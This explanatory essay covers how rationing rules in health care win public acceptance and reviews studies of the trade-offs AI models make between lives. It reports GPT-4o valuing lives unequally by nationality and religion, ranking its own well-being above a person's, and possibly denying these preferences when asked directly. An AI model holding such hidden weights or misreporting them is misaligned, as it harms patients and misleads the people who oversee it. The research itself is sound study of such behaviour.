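Keßler and Krumpal call these "procedures", but they are rules about who gets what, and nobody in the study received a hearing or an appeal. The Portsmouth experiment on redistributing income left open whether people regard maximising total benefit as a kind of fairness, and in this study they did. In the individual cases, an 80% chance of survival instead of 20% raised a patient's chance of getting the ventilator by 30 percentage points, and being 75 instead of 25 lowered it by 28. But both patients faced death in every case, and someone who would save the patient with better odds might not agree that treating 200 sore feet should take priority over treating one patient's heart.

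The ratings also predicted some decisions poorly. People gave the quality-of-life rule 3.8, slightly above the middle of the scale, but a disability lowered a patient's chance of getting the ventilator by only 1 percentage point, indistinguishable from zero. The effect was not significantly larger among people who called the rule fair. They seem to have approved of the rule in general but declined to apply it against a disabled patient. A health service that relied on the ratings could adopt a quality-of-life rule in good faith and have the same trouble with disability groups that Oregon had.

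Lotteries did badly as a general rule, but 62% of participants chose to draw lots at least once when they could. Perhaps they saw a lottery as an acceptable way to settle a close case. *Lottery or triage?* (Thomas, Rooper and colleagues, 2026) used random assignment and a larger sample of 15,380 people in 14 countries, surveyed during the pandemic. Half read that a lottery would decide which nurses got a COVID-19 vaccine, and the other half read that a committee of expert physicians would decide. Average agreement that the method was appropriate was 37 out of 100 for the lottery and 61 for the committee.

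The committee won more approval than the lottery in every country, by margins ranging from about 30 points in Chile to 7 in India. Random assignment means the difference in method caused the difference in approval. But a committee would also choose different nurses than a lottery would, so the result doesn't show that people like committees as such. Participants may have expected the doctors to vaccinate those at greatest risk, which a lottery can't do. To isolate the effect of the procedure, the researchers would have had to tell everyone that the same nurses got the vaccine under both methods.

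### NICE and its open threshold

No experiment lasts long enough to show whether people will go on accepting a rule after years of refusals. The best evidence on this comes from institutions, but their procedures were not randomly assigned, and the institutions differ in many other ways.

NICE uses a stated threshold range for cost per QALY. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 from the early 2000s until 1 April 2026, when it rose to £25,000 to £35,000. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* notes that NICE committees have discretion within and beyond this range. NICE publishes its reasoning, consults on drafts and hears appeals, much as Daniels and Sabin recommended.

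From 2002, NICE asked a Citizens Council of 30 lay people to debate the values behind its decisions, such as whether age should matter. The Council met for a few days at a time and heard from experts. NICE did not always take its advice. In 2006 most members wanted the rule of rescue to count in exceptional cases, but NICE refused. In 2008 most members wanted NICE to consider how severe an illness is. NICE later replaced the Council with another programme of public discussions.

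In 2008 NICE provisionally rejected several drugs for advanced kidney cancer, and patients and newspapers protested. The following January it introduced an end-of-life premium, the first big exception to the threshold. If patients normally had less than 24 months to live and a drug would give them at least three more months, committees could in effect pay about £50,000 per QALY.

It was doubtful whether the wider public supported NICE's end-of-life premium. Linley and Hughes surveyed 4,118 British adults and reported in 2013 that respondents supported extra priority for severe illness but not for the end of life. In 2022 NICE replaced the premium with a severity weight, which multiplies the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a drug produces by 1, 1.2 or 1.7. The weight depends on how many fewer QALYs patients can expect under current treatment than healthy people of the same age and sex.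 It is 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or 85% of the healthy total, and 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%.

Under the new weight, a hypothetical 40-year-old who could expect 36 QALYs in good health but has only 6 left loses 30, so each QALY her drug provides counts as 1.7. This has the same effect as raising the upper limit for her drug from £35,000 to £59,500. A hypothetical 80-year-old who could expect 6 QALYs but has 1 left loses 5, or 83%, and gets no extra weight. He might well have qualified for the old premium, because he is likely to die within two years. With only a quarter of a QALY left, he would lose 96% and get the full weight of 1.7.

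NICE intended the new weight to cost about the same overall as the old premium, so the change moved money from some dying patients to severely ill people who were not about to die. The change caused far less anger than the kidney-cancer decisions. People may have agreed with it, as the survey suggests, but a table of weights also attracts less attention than a patient being unable to get a particular drug.

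The openness of NICE's process is one possible reason the threshold has survived. Another is that NICE rejects few medicines. It evaluates around 70 a year and recommends 91% of them, which leaves roughly six or seven refusals. Companies often cut their prices to get below the threshold. When refusals of cancer drugs stayed unpopular, the government set up a separate fund in 2011 that paid for many of those drugs.

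NICE also avoids the comparison that made Oregon's list look absurd. It judges each drug against a cost-effectiveness threshold and publishes no ranking of treatments, so nobody reads that tooth caps rank above surgery. The lack of a ranking also makes it hard to see who loses. By the earlier estimate of displaced care, other patients lose between two and seven QALYs for each one bought at £35,000, but those patients have no draft decision to object to.

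The latest increase in the cost-effectiveness threshold owed little to public deliberation. *Benchmarking the UK's cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026), by the ABPI, the drug companies' trade association, explains that the government announced the increase as part of a pharmaceutical trade deal with the United States. NICE could not make the change without a direction from the health secretary, and the government proposed a new power to give such directions. NICE defended this, arguing that elected ministers should decide overall spending in a tax-funded service. It expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year because of the increase.

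A follower of Daniels and Sabin might regret that a trade negotiation changed the threshold, while someone who cares most about democratic authority might prefer that a minister decide rather than a committee. The change was a missed opportunity to study perceived legitimacy, because surveys before and after it could have shown whether people trusted the threshold less once they knew how it had been changed.

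### Ten years of argument about kidneys

The United States rewrote its rules for allocating kidneys from dead donors between 2004 and 2014. David Robinson, a scholar of public algorithms, describes the process in *Voices in the Code* and in a talk for the research institute Data & Society. Under the previous rules, older patients often got kidneys from younger donors that would outlast them, while younger patients got kidneys from older donors and later needed another transplant. A federal regulation from 2000 required the transplant network to balance efficient use of organs against fair access.

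The first plan came close to purely maximising the life years gained from transplants. The network would estimate each patient's gain, much as the British liver score does, and favour those who would gain most. The independent registry that analyses transplant data simulated the plan and found that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half.

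The network held a public meeting about the plan in a Dallas hotel in February 2007. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, spoke after the doctors and academics. He had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, and had put off the need for a transplant by staying healthy. The plan would penalise that effort, because patients who stayed healthy for longer would be older when they joined the list. Grawe's daughters, who had the same disease, would face the same problem. The network dropped the plan after the meeting.

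A utilitarian can answer Grawe that the plan gave kidneys to the young because they would live longer with them, not to judge anyone's conduct. But Grawe also identified a bad incentive that should worry a utilitarian too, since patients might do better by letting their kidneys fail sooner.

The second plan would have given the best 20% of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, and the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that the government objected that this broke the law against age discrimination in federally funded programmes. In 2012 the network proposed a compromise that kept the special treatment of the best 20% and distributed the others mostly by waiting time. It took effect on 4 December 2014. Eidelson (2013) reported that the network's kidney committee estimated the plan would gain 8,380 years of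 life annually.

Age did not disappear from the rule. To find the 20% of patients who should live longest, the network uses a formula that *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* sets out. For a patient who has been on dialysis and has never had a transplant, it is:

score = 0.047A + 0.315L + D × (1.262 − 0.015A − 0.099L)

A is the number of years by which the patient's age exceeds 25, L is the logarithm of years on dialysis plus one, and D is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. A lower score means longer expected survival. After two years on dialysis, a 30-year-old without diabetes scores 0.58 and a 60-year-old without diabetes scores 1.99. The 30-year-old would score 1.66 with diabetes, about the same as a 53-year-old without it.

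So the network gave up matching most kidneys openly by age, but for the best kidneys it kept a survival score that depends heavily on age. Critics called this score discriminatory too. It survived, perhaps because it affects only a fifth of the kidneys, or because such a score is easier to defend than an age band.

The compromise also changed how the network counts waiting time. The network used to count from when a hospital listed a patient, which favored patients with good access to doctors. It now counts from when a patient begins dialysis. After the change, the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly.

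Robinson thinks the long debate made people accept the result. In the talk, Robinson argued that debate creates opinions as well as revealing them, and that the participants gradually came to believe in the process. They never reached consensus, but were "sort of worn down" until they could live with a compromise they had helped to make.

Robinson read thousands of pages of documents and interviewed participants, so this judgment is informed, but it has no comparison group. Those who stayed for ten years may have been more willing to compromise from the start. The age discrimination objection would have blocked the second plan even if every patient had liked it. People who were worn down may have stopped objecting without believing that the result was legitimate. A survey of patients who never attended a meeting would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

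The argument about outcomes has continued. *Fixing a Mismatch* contends that the system still wastes years of kidney function and should match older kidneys with older patients. *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation* argues that a related idea, giving young adults more priority, would probably fail both legally and ethically. The network, OPTN, has been working on a single score that would let people see how much weight each factor carries. In 2022, it had 431 participants compare pairs of patient profiles to help choose the weights (OPTN 2022).

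### When a good procedure hides a bad rule

If people approve of a decision because somebody heard them, an official can win approval without improving the decision. The students who commented after the experimenter had set their target thought the procedure fairer, although their comments could not change the target. People also rated a program higher when it had an overseer, even though the overseer corrected no errors. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate.

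For ten years the participants in the kidney debate argued about age and hardly discussed geography, although the registry's own analysis showed that where patients lived affected their chance of a kidney more than any other factor that shouldn't matter. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because lungs from nearby New Jersey went first to patients there. Her lawsuit led the network to abandon its old zones for lungs within days and later for kidneys, a change the participants had not attempted in ten years of consultation. Patients who never reached the waiting list had even less chance of being heard, since many of them lacked a doctor who would refer them.

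Defenders of participation can reply that a private committee would probably have ignored geography too, and would not have published the figures that exposed the omission. They can also argue that people sometimes recognize sham participation. Robert Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that giving people a say could make them angrier about an unfair result once they learned that others also thought it unfair. A hospital that holds a hearing after making its decision may therefore gain patients' approval only until they learn that others think the decision unfair.

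An experiment could test both claims. Researchers would assign people to a good rule or a bad one, and to a hearing that could change the rule, a hearing that could not, or no hearing. They would measure approval, later tell everyone how much the hearing had affected the rule, and then measure approval again. If the hearing that could not change the rule still raised approval of the bad rule after people learned it had no effect, the worry would be justified.

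For a real institution, a rough substitute is to compare what people asked for with what changed. The kidney network dropped its first plan after patients objected. NICE's Citizens Council asked for severity to count in 2008 and got a general severity weight in 2022, but its request about the rule of rescue never became policy. This comparison can show that participants had influence, but not whether they used it well. The kidney patients who persuaded the network to give up maximising life years may have been right about fairness, but some younger patients will have died sooner because of the change.

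## Tests of the trade-offs that AI models make

The patients who objected to the first American kidney plan knew what it would do because the network had published it. If a hospital asked a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose between two patients, the hospital would have no such plan to publish, because nobody would have written down how much an extra year of life or a dependent child counted. Researchers can only estimate those weights from the model's answers.

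### From choices to an exchange rate

In the best-known method, from *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues describe two states of the world to a model and ask which it would prefer. For example, 100 people from one country survive an illness in one state, and 500 people from a different country survive it in the other. The model may reply only "A" or "B". They repeat each question several times, with the options in both orders.

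They then look for scores, called utilities, that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because a model does not always give the same answer. The chance that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. To compare quantities, the researchers fit a curve for each group of people:

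U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of people saved, and ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. An exchange rate is the number of people in one group who must be saved to give the same utility as saving one person in another.

The following example uses invented figures for two countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | 0.5 ln N + 1 | 0.5 ln N |
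| Utility of saving 100 people | 3.30 | 2.30 |
| People saved for a utility of 3.30 | 100 | 739 |

The exchange rate is 7.4 lives in B for one in A. If every variance is 0.5, the model saves 100 people from A instead of 100 from B in 84% of choices.

An exchange rate can look more extreme than the preference behind it. In this example, doubling the number of people saved in B adds only 0.35 to the utility, so the model would choose saving 200 people in B over saving 100 people in B only about 64% of the time. If a were 2 instead of 0.5 and the gap between the curves stayed the same, the exchange rate would be 1.6. A large rate may therefore mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that the number of people saved has little effect on its choices. The penalty in the Dutch insurance survey was ambiguous in the same way.

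### Lives in different countries

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, gave answers that implied one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. Its answers also ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and implied that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives. When Mazeika and colleagues compared quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) for particular individuals, GPT-4o's answers placed its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

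The paper says that the model "may deny" preferring one country's people if asked directly. It does not report how often the model did so, so the evidence for the denial is weaker than the evidence for the preference.

The answers were far from random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a loop, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Most of the experiments used 23 models, all released by the end of 2024. Companies have since replaced nearly all of them, so the specific rates are out of date, but other researchers have applied the method to newer models.

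### Order, forced answers and wording

GPT-4o sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first, as it did when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking "A" reflects indifference in a forced choice, and they average over both orders to cancel it out. The example supports their conclusion, because the pattern appeared only at $3,000, where the two options were close in value to the model.

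The forced choice is a more serious problem, because the model had no option to rate all lives equally. If it consistently broke ties in favour of poorer countries, for instance, it would seem to value lives unequally even if it did not. Varying how many people each option saves helps to rule this out, since a tie-breaker should stop mattering once one option saves many more people.

Rewording the test made GPT-4o's preferences between groups much weaker but did not reverse them. In the original test, the model had to choose which state of the world it would prefer. A critic who reran the test pointed out that this is closer to choosing which piece of news to hear than to choosing whom to save. News that an American has survived malaria also implies that an American caught malaria, which is unusual and bad. When the critic added to each option a statement that the people in the other option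 would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christians per atheist to 1.4.

An informal repeat from 2025, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, used a similar method to test how newer models value people of different races and sexes, and found only one model that treated the groups roughly equally. The objection about wording applies here too. Readers who discussed it noticed a large difference between the values for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", although the two labels describe the same people, so the models may have been responding partly to the tone of the label.

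One of those readers quoted Mantas Mazeika as saying that the rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before they answered. The reader thought this made the original finding much less important, because a model that really decided who lives would surely reason first. Another replied that hospitals and armies are often in a hurry and may prefer a cheaper model that answers at once. Both could be right about different uses, since a transplant service has time to let a model reason about a waiting list, while an emergency department may want an answer in seconds.

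### The same choice inside different tasks

People rarely ask a model questions like these outside a task, and the task can change the answer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models compared 50 outcomes, such as deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money and events like nuclear war. They made each comparison without a task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They could reason briefly before choosing.

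The overall order of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and outcomes about human life were among the less stable. For six of the seven regions, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing one death there when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

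Trhlik and colleagues also compared the money equivalent of a human life across five tasks, and found that the highest value was typically 1.89 times the lowest. Some of that gap must be chance, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. The values for any two tasks usually differed by a factor of about 1.4. These rates are ratios of utilities, so they are not comparable with the ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o, which comes from the log curves.

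The bare question was also a poor baseline, because only the Reddit post produced rankings further from those in the other settings. A hospital could therefore learn little about how a model will sort its patients from a rate measured with bare questions. It could not simply use the figures from these tasks either, since none of the tasks was medical.

Some unequal rates are also not clearly mistakes. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) examined how much compensation models would set for a one-hour delay in different countries. The amounts varied by country, and some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. The paper takes no position on whether the variation is unfair, because wages and living costs differ between countries. A model that set higher compensation in richer countries would be valuing people's time differently according to wealth, a kind of distinction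 that US agencies mostly avoid by applying one value of a statistical life to everybody.

### Answers to a quiz and decisions in use

All these results are answers to hypothetical questions, and a model could easily tell a list of options marked A and B from a real case with pages of medical notes. Mazeika and colleagues tried to get closer to behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, but these questions were also hypothetical.

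Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect how well they work. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved by nationality, religion or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking, so the newer models, like those of 2024, ranked lives coherently.

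Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. If the rankings worked as goals, models should have written better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked high.

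| What varied between the two entries | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea to do the task well or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. This is fairly strong evidence against the fear that these models were trying to bring about a world in which some nationalities live and others die.

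This evidence is much less informative about hospitals that ask a model for advice. A doctor who asks a model to choose between two patients is asking a question much like those in the quiz, and a model with no goals of its own could still give a biased answer. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and others in which models' advice about donations followed their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed. Choosing between patients seems closer to advising on donations than to writing an essay.

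### Who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compare AI models' choices with public judgment more directly. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, cases from earlier studies in which people had decided which of two patients should get a single kidney. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may answer differently.

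When one patient was better placed in every respect, usually more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose the patient whom most people had turned down. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. People also sometimes overlooked a patient's serious crimes if the patient had children to look after, but the models often did not.

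A model could therefore pass an easy test and still disagree with the public on difficult cases. Where it disagrees, it would also tend to give the kind of utilitarian advice that people already distrust.

Some models based nearly every choice on a single characteristic. People generally preferred a younger patient to an older one who drank less, but they made exceptions if the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of other characteristics, while Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In another set of cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose patients with fewer dependents, whereas most people chose those with more.

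The models also varied much less than people did. Across 14 cases, people went against the majority choice 17% of the time, while the models went against their own usual choice between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of a coin flip. People used it across most of the cases, but the models hardly ever did, and rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference. This weakens the complaint that researchers create unequal rates by forcing a choice, because these models rarely avoided choosing when they could. They might do so more often if the patients differed only in nationality, which the study did not test.

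Suppose that people split 60 to 40 over which of two kinds of patient should get a kidney. If doctors split the same way, the less favoured group would get 400 of 1,000 kidneys, but if every hospital used the same model, that group might get none. Dickerson and colleagues worry that one confident answer hides reasonable disagreement and makes the decision harder to contest. However, treating like cases alike is also part of procedural fairness, and any published formula gives the same answer every time. Patients who lose under a published formula at least know the rule and can campaign to change it.

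Agreement with the majority may also be the wrong standard. The score that the American network uses to allocate its best kidneys leaves out drinking, crimes and dependents, so a model that matched the volunteers perfectly would break the network's rule. The volunteers came mostly from rich Western countries, and none of them had to defend a choice to the patient who lost. Their answers are useful for predicting which decisions will cause anger, but the volunteers have no authority to decide who should live.

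### Dividing goods and ranking people

Two of the same researchers, Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna, had earlier tested models on fair division, the problem of sharing several goods among several people. They reported in 2025 that the models' divisions did not match the ones people prefer and that the models failed to use money to even out unequal shares. Some models did much better when they could pick from a list of divisions than when they had to devise one. A model may therefore seem closer to the public's preferences when it must choose between two options than when it must devise a division itself.

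Public services usually need to rank a long list of people. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this consistently. They used the records of patients in an emergency department and of homeless households in St. Louis, where officials rank people for scarce housing. A model compared two cases at a time, and a program combined its choices into a ranking.

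Loops cause trouble here. If a model puts household A before B, B before C and C before A, and the city has one flat, the program has to break the loop somehow, and the family that gets the flat may owe it to a detail of the program. The researchers measure this with a coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (number of loops ÷ largest possible number of loops)

On a long list, at most about a quarter of all sets of three can be loops. If a tenth of the sets are loops, ζ is about 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6. A separate measure compares the rankings from two runs of the whole process. A ranking can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Of the three models, Qwen gave the most stable rankings in all four sets of records but had the most loops in three of them, while Llama had the fewest loops in all four.

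Pokharel and colleagues regard such an arbitrary rank as a procedural harm. Officials who hold a lottery tell people that the result is arbitrary, but a family ranked by a model would assume that its rank reflected its needs.

The study used three small models, already old by 2026, because the data were too sensitive to send to a company's servers. Larger models would probably produce fewer loops, as they did in Mazeika and colleagues' tests. The study also did not measure whether the public would accept the rankings, and a model that always put one ethnic group last would score a perfect 1.

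### A weight that nobody chose

When the EPA valued an older person's life at 37% less than a younger person's, officials had chosen the figure and published it, so protesters could print it on stickers. As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI decided that its model should count ten Americans as equal to one Japanese person. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that such preferences come from the models' training text, since large models from different companies have similar ones. If such a model ranked a patient low, she would have no official to question about the weight and no document to cite in an appeal. She could not know that the weight existed until somebody had run thousands of comparisons.

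Even then, the hospital could dispute the result, because GPT-4o's rates changed so much with the wording and neither wording resembles a request to sort a waiting list. The patient's lawyer would need to know what the model does with the hospital's own instructions and records, and that could change whenever the hospital edited the instructions or the company updated the model.

Human decision-makers also have unstated weights, as Oregon's commissioners did. A model is easier to examine in one respect, because researchers can give it the same case a thousand times and change only the patient's nationality, a test no committee would agree to. A hospital could run this test before using a model on patients, and outsiders could repeat it if the hospital gave them access.

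A weight found by testing a model would still lack the standing of one that someone had adopted. NICE's threshold has critics, but NICE and now ministers are accountable for it. If a hospital found that its model gave less weight to people of some nationalities and published the figure, patients could contest it. Officials would then have to defend the weight as their own or stop using the model.

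## Attempts to build public acceptability into an AI system's objective

If a hospital finds an indefensible weight in its model, it could replace the model's unstated weights with an objective that accounts for what the public will accept. There are at least six ways to do this. In the formulas below, x is a rule for choosing patients and W(x) is the benefit, in QALYs a year, that it produces while in force. A system that maximises W(x) alone will treat the 200 sore feet.

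### Counting the chance that a rule will last

A utilitarian can include public anger in the calculation without giving it any moral weight:

maximise p(x)W(x) + (1 − p(x))W₀

Here p(x) is the chance that the rule survives the public's reaction, and W₀ is the benefit of whatever replaces it if it doesn't. With invented figures:

| | Ambitious rule | Moderate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if it lasts | 1,000 | 800 |
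| Chance of lasting | 40% | 90% |
| Benefit of the fallback | 300 | 300 |
| Expected benefit | 400 + 180 = 580 | 720 + 30 = 750 |

The system chooses the moderate rule. It would choose the ambitious one if that rule's chance of lasting were 65%, which gives 755, or if the fallback were worth 700, which gives 820 for the ambitious rule and 790 for the moderate one. It is sensible to take more risk when failure does little harm, but the system's choice depends on a forecast of public anger, and officials at the EPA and in Boston forecast it badly.

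The formula also favours rules that harm people who can't fight back. Suppose one rule is worth 800 QALYs, takes treatment away from pensioners and has a 50% chance of lasting. Another is worth 600, takes treatment from prisoners and has a 95% chance. The formula gives the first 550 and the second 585. The system would choose the less beneficial rule because prisoners' objections are rarely heeded.

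### Floors and forbidden grounds

A designer can instead treat acceptance as a condition:

maximise W(x), provided that A(x) ≥ a

A(x) is the share of people who would tolerate rule x, and a is the floor, the lowest share that the designer will allow. Suppose that 45% of people would tolerate a rule worth 1,000 QALYs, 62% would tolerate one worth 800, and 71% would tolerate one worth 500. With a floor of 60%, the system picks the rule worth 800. Raising the floor to 70% reduces the benefit by 300 QALYs, and the formula does not determine which floor is right. A small change in the survey's wording could also move a rule above or below the floor.

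The condition can be a list of forbidden grounds instead of a level of public support. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes first excluding any use of AI that violates minimum rights, however well it performs, then comparing the remaining options on performance and other criteria. The rights need their own justification, so a large majority can't remove them. Ahn has not built such a system and reports no data, so we don't know how much health would be lost under these limits. The limits are also hard to write for rationing. A right to life-saving treatment can't be a condition when two patients need the only liver, because every rule would violate it.

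The public could decide which factors an AI may consider. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) reports early surveys on who should get a kidney. The vast majority of participants ruled out race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance, but almost all accepted age and quality of life after a transplant as grounds for choosing. An AI that followed these answers could therefore put old and disabled patients at a disadvantage.

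An AI system can pick up forbidden grounds, such as race, indirectly from other data. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest checking for this by comparing the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and correcting any gap. This check requires the hospital to record race somewhere, even if it hides race from the system that ranks patients.

### A penalty for taboo trades

A third formula subtracts a fixed amount from any rule that trades lives for money:

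maximise W(x) − λT(x)

T(x) is 1 if the rule makes a taboo trade and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty in QALYs. If λ is 250, a rule worth 1,000 QALYs that makes a taboo trade scores 750 and ranks below an inoffensive rule worth 800. If λ is 150, it scores 850 and ranks above the inoffensive rule.

The Dutch surveys showed that a designer would have to estimate λ again for each kind of decision. The penalty is also fixed, so once a rule has incurred it, further taboo trades do not increase it.

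Someone also has to decide which rules count as taboo. A system that wrote its own descriptions could raise its score by calling a saving "reinvestment in other patients", so an auditor would need to check where the money went.

A deeper objection is that the penalty puts a sacred value on the same scale as everything else, which is what Tetlock's participants condemned. A hospital that published λ would announce how many years of other patients' lives it would give up to avoid causing outrage. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question whether people always have such an exchange rate between their values. Someone may firmly believe both in saving the most lives and in protecting her family. Asked to choose between 1,000 strangers and her mother, she may have no answer she endorses, but the formula would still give one.

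### Learning the weights from the public

The most developed approach is to estimate the weights from people's choices. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Kidney exchanges serve patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them, for example because of blood type. Two patients can swap donors if each donor's kidney suits the other patient. With many pairs, the possible swaps become too complicated to work out by hand, so an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that treats the most patients.

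The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics the rules for allocating kidneys ought to consider. Age came up 80 times, though the question had used it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, came up 53 times, and general health 44 times. Next, 289 other people chose between patients who differed in these three respects. The researchers gave each type of patient a score s so that the chance of someone preferring patient i to patient j was

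sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 0.011 |
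| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

For example, the formula predicts that 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60% of people, would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank.

The algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can treat, then uses the scores only to choose among the sets of swaps that treat that many. It will always treat three patients instead of two, whatever their scores. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients.

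They tested the algorithm in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. It matched about 61.7% of the patients with or without the scores. The scores could have reduced the number of transplants, because the choice of whom to treat today affects who is available to swap tomorrow.

The scores greatly changed individual patients' chances of a match. Every type of patient had about a 62% chance without the scores, but when they were used, patients at the top of the table were matched nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Almost all of this change affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with weights that fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and the results hardly changed, because any difference in weight is enough to decide a tie.

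The experiment shows that the method works technically, but it doesn't test the hardest conflict, which is between public preferences and total health. When two sets of swaps treat equally many patients, the public's preferences can decide between them without reducing the number of transplants. The choice between treating 200 sore feet and one heart is not a tie, so public weights that put the heart first would reduce total health by 32 QALYs. Freedman and colleagues also don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which they say should consult patients, donors and surgeons.

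### What the learned weights miss

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about similar choices to see whether simple models fit the way people reason. Many models score each patient by a weighted sum of characteristics, much as the Dutch researchers scored policies, so a patient's second child adds as much to the score as the first. One interviewee rejected this, saying that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Others counted children only if they were young, or counted time on the waiting list only once it approached the five to ten years that patients typically survive on dialysis. Half of the interviewees used a threshold or some other rule that a simple weighted sum can't reproduce.

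Four of the twenty interviewees changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgments. A survey may therefore record a tentative preference as a firm one, though twenty interviews are too few to show how common such changes and doubts are.

A neural network could learn the thresholds and exceptions, but the hospital would struggle to explain the result to a patient. Keswani and colleagues argue that people may distrust a model that reaches the same conclusions they do, but in a different way. Some of their interviewees wanted to use non-medical facts, such as having children, only to break ties. Freedman and colleagues did something similar.

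### Letting the public write the rules

The public could help write the principles a language model follows instead of choosing between patients. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Anthropic then trained a model on the statements that had broad support. About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's own principles, and the model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on those principles.

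This method gives the public real influence over a company's product, but it would help less with rationing. A principle that nearly everyone supports, such as treating people fairly, doesn't settle whether the feet or the heart should come first. Any principle that did would divide the voters, so the method would leave it out.

Mazeika and colleagues, who measured the exchange rates in GPT-4o, tried to change a model's preferences directly. They modelled their method on a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of people who meet to discuss a public question, but used a language model to simulate the citizens. For each of 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes is better, they drew six profiles based on American census data and had the language model answer as each person would. They then trained a smaller model to match the votes. On questions held back for testing, the smaller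 model's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell.

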